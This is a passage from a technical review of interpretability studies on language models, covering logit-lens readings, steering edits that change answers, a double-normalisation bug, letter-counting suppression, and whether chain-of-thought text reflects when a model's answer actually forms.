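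At the onset layer, readability jumped from 32% to 71% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 39 to 48 percentage points in the other three models. It jumped much less for sports (7 to 19 points) than for countries, cities and languages (41 to 52). Rana cannot tell whether this is because sports are not names or because there were only ten sports, all from one type of question.

Before measuring distances, he rescaled the states so that a few very large values would not dominate the results. Because the rescaling itself could produce a sudden jump, he also calculated the ratio of the spacing between centroids to the scatter of questions around them in the original states. This ratio rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a logarithmic scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer accounted for 16% to 32% of the rise, whereas an even rise would have given 5% to 13%. The ratio kept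 rising for about ten layers after that, so states with the same answer continue to converge well after the answer abruptly becomes readable.

A centroid could reflect the type of question or the word about to be written instead of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, at 90% depth, centroids built from one type of question identified the answers to other types 91% of the time, compared with 94% for the usual centroids. The usual centroids still scored 94% after the removal of every direction that the unembedding uses for the answers' names, so a centroid contains more than the output direction of its word. It could still be a plan to write that word, because a plan formed in the middle of the network doesn't have to point in the word's output direction.

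### Moving a state from one answer to another

To test whether the models use the centroids, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and changed the state at one layer to

$$h' = h + (c_{\mathrm{right}} - c_{\mathrm{given}}).$$

Suppose the model answered "Chile" when the right answer was "Argentina". Its state is (5, 2), and the centroids for Chile and Argentina are (4, 1) and (1, 3). Subtracting Chile's centroid and adding Argentina's moves the state to (2, 4). The new state differs from Argentina's centroid by (1, 1), just as the original differed from Chile's, so whatever was particular to the question remains.

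The moves that corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers were made at 90% depth. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2% to 4%, so the direction of the move matters as well as its size. Moves towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases.

None of these controls rules out the possibility that a late move writes the answer directly into the output. At 90% depth, Llama-3.1-8B has only three layers left, and across the four models the moves are 42% to 49% as long as the state. The difference between two late centroids probably includes the difference between the output directions of the two answer words. Adding it would raise the new word's logit even if the remaining layers did nothing. A random move has almost no component in that direction, so it would fail whether or not late moves write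 the answer in. A move towards a third answer would write in that third answer. Rana removed the output directions of the answers' names when he tested readability. Removing them from the moves as well would show whether later layers can turn the rest of a centroid into a word.

The evidence is better around the onset layer, where more of the network has yet to run. Moving the state by 5% to 8% of its length corrected at most 1% of wrong answers at the last depth tested before onset. Moves of about the same size corrected 4% to 16% at the first depth tested at or after onset.

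Rana also tried much larger moves in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and an onset at layer 10. Moves of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2% at layers 3, 6 and 8. Even moves of 44% corrected at most 4% at those early layers, no better than random moves. The 36% is a much smaller effect than the 83% that the same model reached at 90% depth, but it is more convincing because six layers still run after the move.

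Moves in early layers may fail because of their position in the text as well as their layer. Rana changed only the last position of the prompt, whereas Zahedi and colleagues' state copies worked in earlier layers when made at the subject's name. Making Rana's moves at the subject's name would test whether they can change the answer before the onset.

### Right answers in second place

In Rana's study, a wrong answer to an open question was a near miss if the model chose the right answer in at least three of four multiple-choice versions, which differed only in the order of the options. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models and 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Guessing independently on each version would get at least three right in 13 of 256 cases, or about 5%, so the small model's near misses may be mostly luck.

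At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state in near misses, and between fourth and eighth nearest in other errors. This rank separated near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking the answers by the model's final probabilities did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82, so the internal reading added little to the output scores. Neither ranking could flag an error in practice, because both require knowing the right answer. The model's confidence in its reply can be measured without knowing the right answer, but its AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.66.

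### Which failures contain the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used three readers to look for right answers inside failed attempts. They gave 500 factual questions from the PopQA dataset to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

A question counts as a failure if another token containing a letter or digit outscores the first token of the right answer at the output. In a failure, the right token counts as readable if its best score between 40% and 90% depth beats the best score of every decoy. The decoys are the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. With eight decoys, a reader that ranked the tokens at random would put the right one first about 11% of the time.

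| Reader | Failures with the right token readable, across eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Learned translation of each layer, similar to the tuned lens | 33% to 43% |
| Probe trained to tell right tokens from decoys | 27% to 31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |
| All three genuine readers at once | 10% to 16% |

The probe trained on random labels performed close to chance, so the training procedure alone does not explain the other results. But the readers often identified different failures. The Jaccard index between their sets of failures was 0.36 to 0.59 for the logit lens and the learned translation, and 0.25 to 0.35 for the logit lens and the probe.

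In Llama-3.1-8B, the three readers all agreed on 13% of the failures, compared with about 5% expected if they had chosen independently at these rates. They agree more often than chance, but for many individual failures the claim that the model "had" the right answer depends on which reader is used.

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable tokens affect the output. They removed the direction the logit lens reads for the right token, at the layer where the lens gave that token its best score. The final margin of the right answer fell by 1.4 to 3.5, compared with less than 0.1 for a random direction. The model seems to use this information even when it gives a different answer. They treat the result as provisional because their software matched records by question text and may have assigned the wrong layer to repeated questions.

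### Raising the right answer's score

To find out what a failed answer lacks, Ruscio and Thompson measured its support: how far the final normalised state extends along the answer's direction in the unembedding. If $u_a$ is that direction with length 1, the support is $h \cdot u_a$. Their edit replaces it with a target $T$, the median support of answers that the same model got right:

$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u_a)\,u_a .$$

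Suppose the right answer has the unembedding row (2, 0), its rival has (1, 2), and the state is (1, 3). The right answer's logit is 2 and the rival's is 7. Raising the support from 1 to 4 changes the state to (4, 3) and the logits to 8 and 10. The rival still wins because the two rows overlap, so the edit raised both logits. Raising the support to 7 would be enough for the right answer to win, with logits of 14 and 13.

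The edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random edits of the same size. A high rate is expected because the edit sets the answer's logit directly and no layers follow. The result shows that most failures would disappear if the right token had the support normal for a success, but it doesn't explain why that support was missing. In five newer Qwen3 models, the share of failures corrected ranged from 47% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion. In nearly all the remaining cases, we can calculate in advance that the rival token will stay ahead, as in the example.

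Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure in which the logit lens could read the right answer in the middle layers with one in which it could not, matching them on their starting margins. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was clear in only five. These comparisons have the same problem with repeated questions, but they give no reason to think that a readable right answer is close to winning, which would make the failure easier to repair.

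A trend across the dataset suggested that a bias towards common tokens also caused failures. In 67% to 82% of failures, the final state averaged over all questions already favoured the wrong token, and this average state gave higher scores to more common tokens. But removing the direction most closely associated with frequency put the right token first in only 2% to 5% of failures, so the bias turned out to matter little.

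### The same fact in a different format

For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". They took the last position's state three-quarters of the way through the network in the successful run, copied it into the same place in the failing run, and ran the remaining layers. This made the correct token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying in a state from a different question did so in at most 12%.

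They then copied only some of the outputs from the last quarter of the network. The feed-forward outputs were enough in 50% to 90% of cases. The attention outputs were enough in 24% to 64% of cases, but they clearly outperformed attention outputs copied from a different question in only two models.

The comparison with a different question does not establish that the copied state carries the fact. A different question usually has a different answer, so its state would fail even if the successful state held only the answer word. Copying from another question with the same answer would distinguish these explanations. Such a copy would probably work well, because Rana found that states at that depth already lie near the centroid for their answer, whatever the question was.

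### A correct first token and a wrong answer

When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit while the models were writing, the first token was right in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. For instance, a model that should answer "San Diego" might write "San" because of the edit and then continue with "Francisco".

Rana's late moves corrected whole replies in up to 97% of cases. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, because Rana's answers belong to a short list of familiar names, where the first token often determines the rest, while PopQA also asks for people such as the author of a book.

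The location of the edit may also matter. Rana changed a state inside the network, so the layers above it stored results that later tokens could use. Ruscio and Thompson changed the state after the last layer, so their edit can affect the next step only through the written token. A high repair rate for first tokens is therefore not enough to tell how many answers an edit has repaired.

### An error in the last step

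An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study contained a software error that distorted its results. Standard software had already normalised the last state it returned, and the original code normalised it again. In many models, normalisation multiplies each number by a learned weight as well as rescaling the state, so repeating it applies the weights twice.

Multiplying by the learned weights a second time can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the state is (1, 1), the learned weights are (1, 3), and two tokens have the unembedding rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Normalising once gives the state (1, 3) and logits of 4 and 3. Normalising again gives a state of about (0.45, 4.02) and logits of about 1.8 and 4.0, so the second token now has the higher logit.

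Ruscio and Thompson later compared the doubly normalised and corrected states with each model's own outputs on 50 questions. The doubly normalised state matched the model's top token on 16% to 88% of questions, depending on the model, and the corrected state on 96% to 100%. Qwen2.5-3B was the worst case. They had earlier claimed that raising the right answer's support almost never changed this model's choice, but in the revised study it did so in 91% of failures.

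They also withdrew the conclusion that some models are held back by weak support for the right answer and others by strong support for a competing answer. The prompts and questions also changed between versions, so the error may not account for the whole difference. Checking that the lens reproduces the model's own output at the final layer would have exposed the error.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models often work out how many times a letter occurs in a word, but that late layers then suppress the right count. They gave 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the instruction-tuned models reached only about 40%. Base Qwen and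 Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

Linear probes did much better than the models. In most layers, they recovered the count from the state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time. They worked on words that were not in their training data and on questions the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy fell below 80% at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

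The counts are therefore decodable, but the model may not have counted anything. Each probe learned to count one letter. If the state after "apple" contains the word's spelling, a probe for "p" could compute 2 from the spelling, whichever letter the prompt asked about. Running that probe on prompts that ask about "a" would help show whether the state holds the answer or just the spelling.

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. For about 100 wrong answers per model, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one, and found that it widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention module added about 9 percentage points to the gap and the final feed-forward block about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the widening came from the final feed-forward block, which added about 7.5 points.

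The gap can widen even when the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the right answer, "2", a probability of 1% before the final layer, and 60% and 30% after it. The gap grows from 1 to 30 percentage points, but the right answer's probability has risen thirtyfold and its margin is unchanged, because "1" is still twice as likely. The gap also has to end above zero, because the analysis includes only wrong answers. A plot of the margin would show whether the right answer was ever the more likely of the two. *Overthinking the Truth* offers better evidence that later layers override an earlier answer, because its intermediate answers could be more accurate than the final ones.

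Activation patching adds little support, because no attention head consistently restored the right answer. When Datta and colleagues patched one late head in Qwen2.5-3B with its output from a clean prompt, the right answer became less likely, with an effect of about −10% to −15%.

The patching also used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt, so it does not test the failures the claim describes. A model that nearly always answers "1" will favour the right count whenever that count is 1. A direct test would remove the output of the final feed-forward block on wrongly answered prompts and check whether the model then favours the right count.

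### Swapping a step on the way to an answer

An edit is less likely to supply the answer directly if it inserts a word other than the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

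Unlike the MicroLens edit, this swap exchanges the amounts of the two words' directions in the state. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the directions, $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ the operation that exchanges two numbers, then

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Suppose the first number in a state measures "spider", the second measures "ant", and the state is (3, 1, 5). The swap gives (1, 3, 5), and everything unrelated to the two words stays the same.

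Gurnee and colleagues applied such swaps to 50 two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The study gives success rates only for each model as a whole, though it does report how strongly swaps at individual depths shifted the answer.

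The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would insert part of the answer. To test this, they also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. If swapping the intermediate word worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Instead, the swap of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

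The model might also reach the answer without using the intermediate word as a step. "France" and "Paris" could share a general French component, which the model combines with "capital city" to get "Paris". Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the shared component. The difference in timing is evidence against this too, since swapping either word should affect a shared component about equally.

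Other examples are harder to explain by word overlap. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B, depending on whether the outcome had made it happy or sad. Exchanging the directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice in both cases, although neither word is connected to A or B outside that prompt. These are individual demonstrations, though, and give no success rate.

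For each of 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues also measured the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the states from other prompts that implied it. They then split each average into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens directions typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the average, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in just 6% when the relevant lens directions were held at their original values. The lens therefore reads the part of a state's representation of "China" that affects these answers, while most of that representation has little effect on them.

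### Arithmetic, and readings that go unused

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". The top-ranked value in the Jacobian lens was 21 at about 71% depth, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. They then tested these depths without the lens, patching one layer at a time using mean differences between sums with different intermediate values. This patching is almost the same edit as Rana's move between centroids.

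Replacing 21 with 30, for example, should give 67. Edits to the first intermediate value changed the answer when made at about 71% depth, but not much earlier or later. Edits to the second worked at about 79% depth, and edits to the answer worked only in the last few layers. Late edits to 21 failed even though they were closer to the output, so proximity cannot explain why these edits work.

Swaps along the lens directions gave a similar result in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 produced 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 produced 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so later layers must have performed different operations on the same inserted number. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model may carry out the first addition in a form the lens does not capture.

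It is unclear how far the arithmetic results generalise. In a larger test, the same swap had to work for several questions about one concept, such as a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while swaps between number words worked in none of 48. The swap failed more often when the original concept was weakly present in the lens beforehand. The model may represent numbers in a way that does not match the directions for their names.

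A concept can also be about as readable in one task as in another but affect the output in only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates across four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer on nearly every trial when Claude had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when Claude had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The sample was small, with only eight passages.

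### How much the model still had to do

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because the models had different amounts of work left to do after the edits. This table omits the letter-counting study because its patches did not test the failures the study was meant to explain.

| Edit | Computation left after the edit | Could the edit supply the answer by itself? | Success |
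|---|---|---|---|
| Ruscio and Thompson: raise the right token's support in the final state | None for that token | Yes, by design | 83% to 92% of first tokens |
| Rana: move to the right centroid at 90% depth | About a tenth of the layers | Probably in part | 83% to 97% of replies |
| Rana: move at the onset layer of Llama-3.2-1B, at 17% of the state's length | Six of 16 layers | Less likely | 36% of replies |
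| Gurnee and colleagues: swap an intermediate concept | The step from the concept to the answer | Unlikely, because the inserted word is not the answer | 54% to 70% of first choices |

Readings and interventions agree best after the onset layer, at the position where the model is about to answer. They disagree before the onset layer, where Rana's weak readings may reflect associations with the subject's name that the model does not use at that position.

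A single onset layer is not enough to describe when an edit will work on a question with several steps. The arithmetic results suggest that each intermediate value has its own range of layers where edits work, starting once the model has computed the value and ending once later layers have used it. A patch outside that range can fail even when the value is still readable.

The studies of wrong answers leave the cause in dispute. Rana and Ruscio and Thompson both found right answers that were readable but ranked second or lower, which could happen without any layer suppressing them. Datta and colleagues attribute the loss to late suppression. Tracking the right answer's margin through each failed run and removing the late components that lower it would show which explanation fits a given model.

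## When the answer settles during written reasoning

Most of the evidence so far comes from single passes through a model's layers. During written reasoning, a model's preference can also change from one token to the next. Three claims about this are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that the answer was readable early, that the model did not use the text it wrote afterwards, and that the text is an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

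### Scoring a verdict before it appears

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple yes/no questions about sums and computed the margin of "yes" over "no" after every token of the reply, using whole phrases such as "Verdict: yes". Three definitions turn these margins into a timeline:

- Answer onset is the first token at which a program can extract the verdict from the text.
- Commitment is the first token before onset at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 and after which it stays ahead until onset.
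- The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

In this invented reply, the verdict "yes" appears at token 8.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of "yes" | 3 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

"Yes" is ahead by 3 at token 1, but this doesn't count because "no" then overtakes it. "Yes" is ahead again at token 4 and reaches the threshold at token 6, so the lead is two tokens. The fall to 1.5 at token 7 makes no difference, because only a change of leader would cancel the commitment.

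Scoring both verdicts at a given point in the reply, such as token 20, measures how strongly the model favours each one at that point. Cutting the reply there and letting the model finish it again does not work with greedy decoding, because the same text always produces the same next token. The model would repeat the rest of the reply and reach the original verdict wherever the cut was made, even after token 1. The test would therefore date commitment to the start of every reply, even one in which the preference changed six times.

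### How early the preference settled

Zhang and colleagues used three versions of a question about whether four numbers have an even sum and one question about which of two sums is larger. They later repeated the experiment with stricter reply templates.

| Task | Mean lead, in tokens | Mean lead with stricter template | Mean changes of leader per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 17.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
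| Even sum, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Larger sum | 31.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

The definition guarantees a lead of at least one token whenever commitment occurs, so it means little that every average is positive. The size of the lead is more informative and depends heavily on the template.

The template for even sums also reveals the answer before the verdict. Its third line contains the total, and its fourth states whether the total is even or odd. The total comes roughly ten tokens before the verdict, which is close to the median lead of 9 or 10 tokens in the three original versions. In a typical reply, the preference may therefore settle just as the model writes the total, from which any reader could work out the verdict. Measuring the lead from the end of the total would test this.

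The question about the larger sum offers better evidence of an early preference. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that a monitor could apply during writing, which was to stop once the margin reaches 2 and the last three margins favour the same answer. The rule usually stopped at or near the first token. The answer ahead at that point matched the model's final answer in 95% of replies for the larger sum, but in only 51% to 52% for even sums, no better than chance. The model often began the even-sum replies with a strong preference that it later dropped.

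Rules tuned on some replies predicted the verdict in about 90% to 100% of others. But each rule applied only after a set fraction of the reply, a point that is easy to identify in a five-line template and hard to identify in free text. A linear readout of the margin from layer 21 also depended on the format it was trained on. Its correlation with the true margin was about 0.95 for a familiar prompt, but 0.44 for the reworded prompt when the training data excluded that wording.

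To test whether this preference controls the answer, the researchers pushed states in layer 24 along the direction that their readout used. The strongest push moved the margin by 0.115 on average, about 4% of its typical size. It changed which answer was ahead in 1.6% of states and did not change any written verdict in a small test. This edit can't control the answer, but it was too weak to show much about what a large change in the preference would do.

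### A step-by-step measure across benchmarks

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers longer reasoning, in nine open models and seven benchmarks. The researchers split each piece of reasoning into steps and made two yes/no readings at every step. The internal reading is "yes" if the logit lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. The text reading is "yes" if the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the reasoning so far. If $b_t$ and $a_t$ are the two readings at step $t$, the timing agreement over $T$ steps is

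$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[b_t = a_t],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the average was 61.9%.

Four invented ten-step examples show what the score can and cannot distinguish.

| Example | Lens first passes 0.3 | Correct answer first appears in the text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 8 | 40% |
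| B | Step 8 | Step 2 | 40% |
| C | Step 2 | Step 2 | 100% |
| D | Never | Never | 100% |

In A, the model may have settled on its answer well before writing it. B has the same score although the text came first, which can happen when a model lists all the options before choosing one. In D, the model gives a wrong answer, but the score is perfect because both readings track the correct answer, so neither could show when the model settled on the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the answer the model eventually gives.

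The threshold of 0.3 matters little, since average agreement changed by less than 0.003 as the researchers varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It is more worrying that similar models gave very different results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version. This gap seems more likely to come from how the models format their answers than from how they reason.

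The researchers acknowledge that the lens may also be detecting the model's commitment to a token instead of its knowledge of the solution. In one maths problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression must be at least 16, but the lens gave "16" a probability of zero at that step. The probability reached 1 at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." A tuned lens gave the same yes/no reading on at least 99% of steps, but it also predicts the next token, so it could have the same problem.

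### What the 58% counts

The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, they call "confabulated steps", in which the model keeps writing after its answer has settled. The rule for this type requires only that the two readings disagree and that the correct answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. A probability that stays near zero after the answer has appeared in the text would also meet this rule.

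Gemma 3 27B shows how this can go wrong. It compresses its logits, which kept the probabilities too low to trigger three of the other detectors, so all 5,880 of its mismatches went into the "confabulated" group. Without this model, the confabulated share falls only to 56.5%, but the same rule applies to the other models' mismatches.

About 85% of the "confabulated" steps came from reasoning in which the lens did not pass its threshold at least two steps before the answer appeared in writing. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 99.4%, and the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the lens reading. The 58.0% is therefore the share of mismatches with a flat reading, and the share in which the model had already decided could be much lower.

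In a follow-up check, the leading answer never changed during 1,704 of these steps, and the correct answer's average probability was 0.85. The readings in this subset were usually high as well as flat. But this subset covers less than 2% of the steps, and the rule had already selected steps where the probability barely moved.

To test whether the lens reading affects the answer, the researchers edited the correct answer's direction $d$ in a state $h$:

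$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's component along $d$, and larger values reverse it. If the state extends 2 units along $d$, the edit changes that to 0 when $\alpha$ is 1 and to −18 when $\alpha$ is 10. The study tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA, a test of reasoning about invented categories, where the model's answer switched between right and wrong in 11 of 20 cases (55%).

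Choosing the strongest setting after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, and the study reports no comparison with a random direction. In one example with $\alpha = 10$, the model produced only repeated fragments of the answer. If an answer becomes wrong because the model can no longer write coherently, that doesn't show that the model relied on an early decision. Results for $\alpha = 1$ alone, compared with a random direction, would be more useful.

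### Answers readable before any reasoning

The readings above were taken during reasoning, but Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the reasoning starts. They trained a simple probe on the model's state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict which of two answers the model would eventually give. The probe compares each state with the difference between the average states for "yes" and "no" answers.

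They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether behaviour is acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and deduce the order of objects. For 50 correct answers per model and task, the researchers also replaced the reasoning with three dots or with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

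| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% | 7% | 68% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 6% | 32% |

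The probe was weakest on logical deduction for every model, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out these answers while they write. That fits the MicroLens study, in which answers to ordering puzzles were rarely readable before the reasoning began.

However, the answer may be available even when a probe performs poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC for logical deduction was 0.69, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 correct answers. The model could reach them without written steps, either from information the probe missed or by computing the answer in the few tokens after the colon. The prompt still contained worked examples with reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from those as well, the model's accuracy on the task was 72.4%, compared with 83.2% with reasoning.

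A probe that predicts the answer accurately can also be detecting something less specific than a decision. When the researchers passed the probe directions through the unembedding, the top words tended to be general concepts such as "impossible". If the model's internal state represents an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima as impossible, a probe can easily predict the answer from it, whether or not the model has yet connected that concept to a "yes".

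### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

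- A probe read the model's states up to that point.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- A second language model read only the text and named the answer it was heading for, or replied "N/A".

The probe had to draw on many token positions. On the easier questions, a probe that used a weighted combination of the states of all tokens so far was 88.0% accurate in DeepSeek-R1, compared with 31.9% for a probe that read a single token's state. A weighted probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%. A probe can therefore read the answer from the tokens' states together, but not from every token's state alone. Cox and colleagues could use a simpler probe because they always read the same position.

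On the easier questions, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader did so only later. On the harder ones, all three started lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing without revealing an answer that it already strongly favours. They measure this by the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, respectively.

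The score can be near zero even when the text lags behind the internal reading. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% while the text reader's rises from 20% to 60%. Both gain 40 points, so the score is zero, although the probe is 40 points ahead throughout. The text reader also had instructions not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" when in doubt, which may have widened the gap on easy questions by delaying its answers.

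The answers to hard questions were also partly readable at the start. When DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning, either the probe or the forced answer, or both, matched the final answer about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent guesses among four options.

Model size had an effect similar to that of question difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, the probe started near chance in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 but was accurate almost immediately in the full 671-billion-parameter model. A small model may need several steps to work out an answer that a large model can recall.

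### Does reasoning help most where it is least revealing?

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* appears to contradict these results. Across five models and seven benchmarks, timing agreement correlated at −0.42 with the accuracy gained from written reasoning. The text thus seemed to be a less reliable guide to when an answer formed in settings where written reasoning improved accuracy more. By contrast, Cox and colleagues found that early answers were hardest to read where reasoning helped most, and Boppana and colleagues found the text more revealing on hard questions.

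Much of the conflict comes from treating low agreement as a sign that the answer formed early. Agreement can also be low because the answer appears in the text before the lens detects it, and an answer that forms early and appears early gives perfect agreement. The study measured the share of cases in which the lens passed its threshold by the midpoint of the reasoning. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between that share and the agreement score was 0.05.

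The correlation of −0.42 also depends on one benchmark, ProsQA, and becomes +0.09 without it. Accuracy on ProsQA was near zero when the models answered directly and above 94% with reasoning. Yet each question offers two categories, so guessing should succeed about half the time. The near-zero score suggests that many direct answers were in the wrong form. If so, reasoning helped on ProsQA partly because it gave the models room to answer properly.

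The studies also read the models at different times. A model could have no answer to a ProsQA question at the colon, reach one in its first reasoning step and then write thirty more steps. Cox and colleagues' probe would correctly detect no answer, because it reads the state before the reasoning begins. The lens would also be correct in detecting the answer at step 1, long before it appeared in the text.

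The link between useful reasoning and unreadable early answers is also weaker than it looks. Reasoning raised average accuracy by similar amounts on logical deduction (9.7 percentage points) and sports (9.4), but the AUROC was 0.75 on logical deduction and 0.91 on sports. In Gemma 2 2B, reasoning did not help with logical deduction, yet the early answer was still hardest to read on that task. The number of steps a question takes may affect how readable the early answer is more than the accuracy gained from reasoning does. Recalling which sport someone plays takes one step, while ordering three objects takes several.

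The studies therefore don't establish a general conflict between useful reasoning and revealing reasoning. To test for one, researchers would need to track each model's own answer from the colon to the verdict on a single set of questions, and compare when the answer settles with how much reasoning improves accuracy.

### Whether the later text was used

On the anachronisms task, the models' answers could be read almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and removing the reasoning rarely changed them. But misleading reasoning changed them in 52% to 78% of cases, more than on any other task. Being able to read an answer early is therefore poor evidence that the later text has no influence on it.

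Stopping the reasoning early tests more directly whether the rest was necessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once their probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On the harder ones, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy, with 50% fewer tokens. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, although the later reasoning may have corrected mistakes on some questions without this showing in the averages.

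*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a similar test of its "confabulated" steps. In 2,088 cases where only that detector had fired strongly, the researchers cut the reasoning at one such step and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. But they chose the step where the correct answer had its highest probability, so a cut there should do well even if the later text was useful.

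The advantage of stopping at a step the detector flagged, rather than at a neighbouring step, also varied by task. It was 8.0 points on ordering puzzles and about zero on the harder mathematics and graduate-level science tasks.

A second test kept the full reasoning but replaced one step with text of the same length from another question. Replacing a "confabulated" step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the models made little use of the "confabulated" steps. But replacing even a random step had little effect, perhaps because another step often contained the same result. Replacing all the later steps together would avoid this problem.

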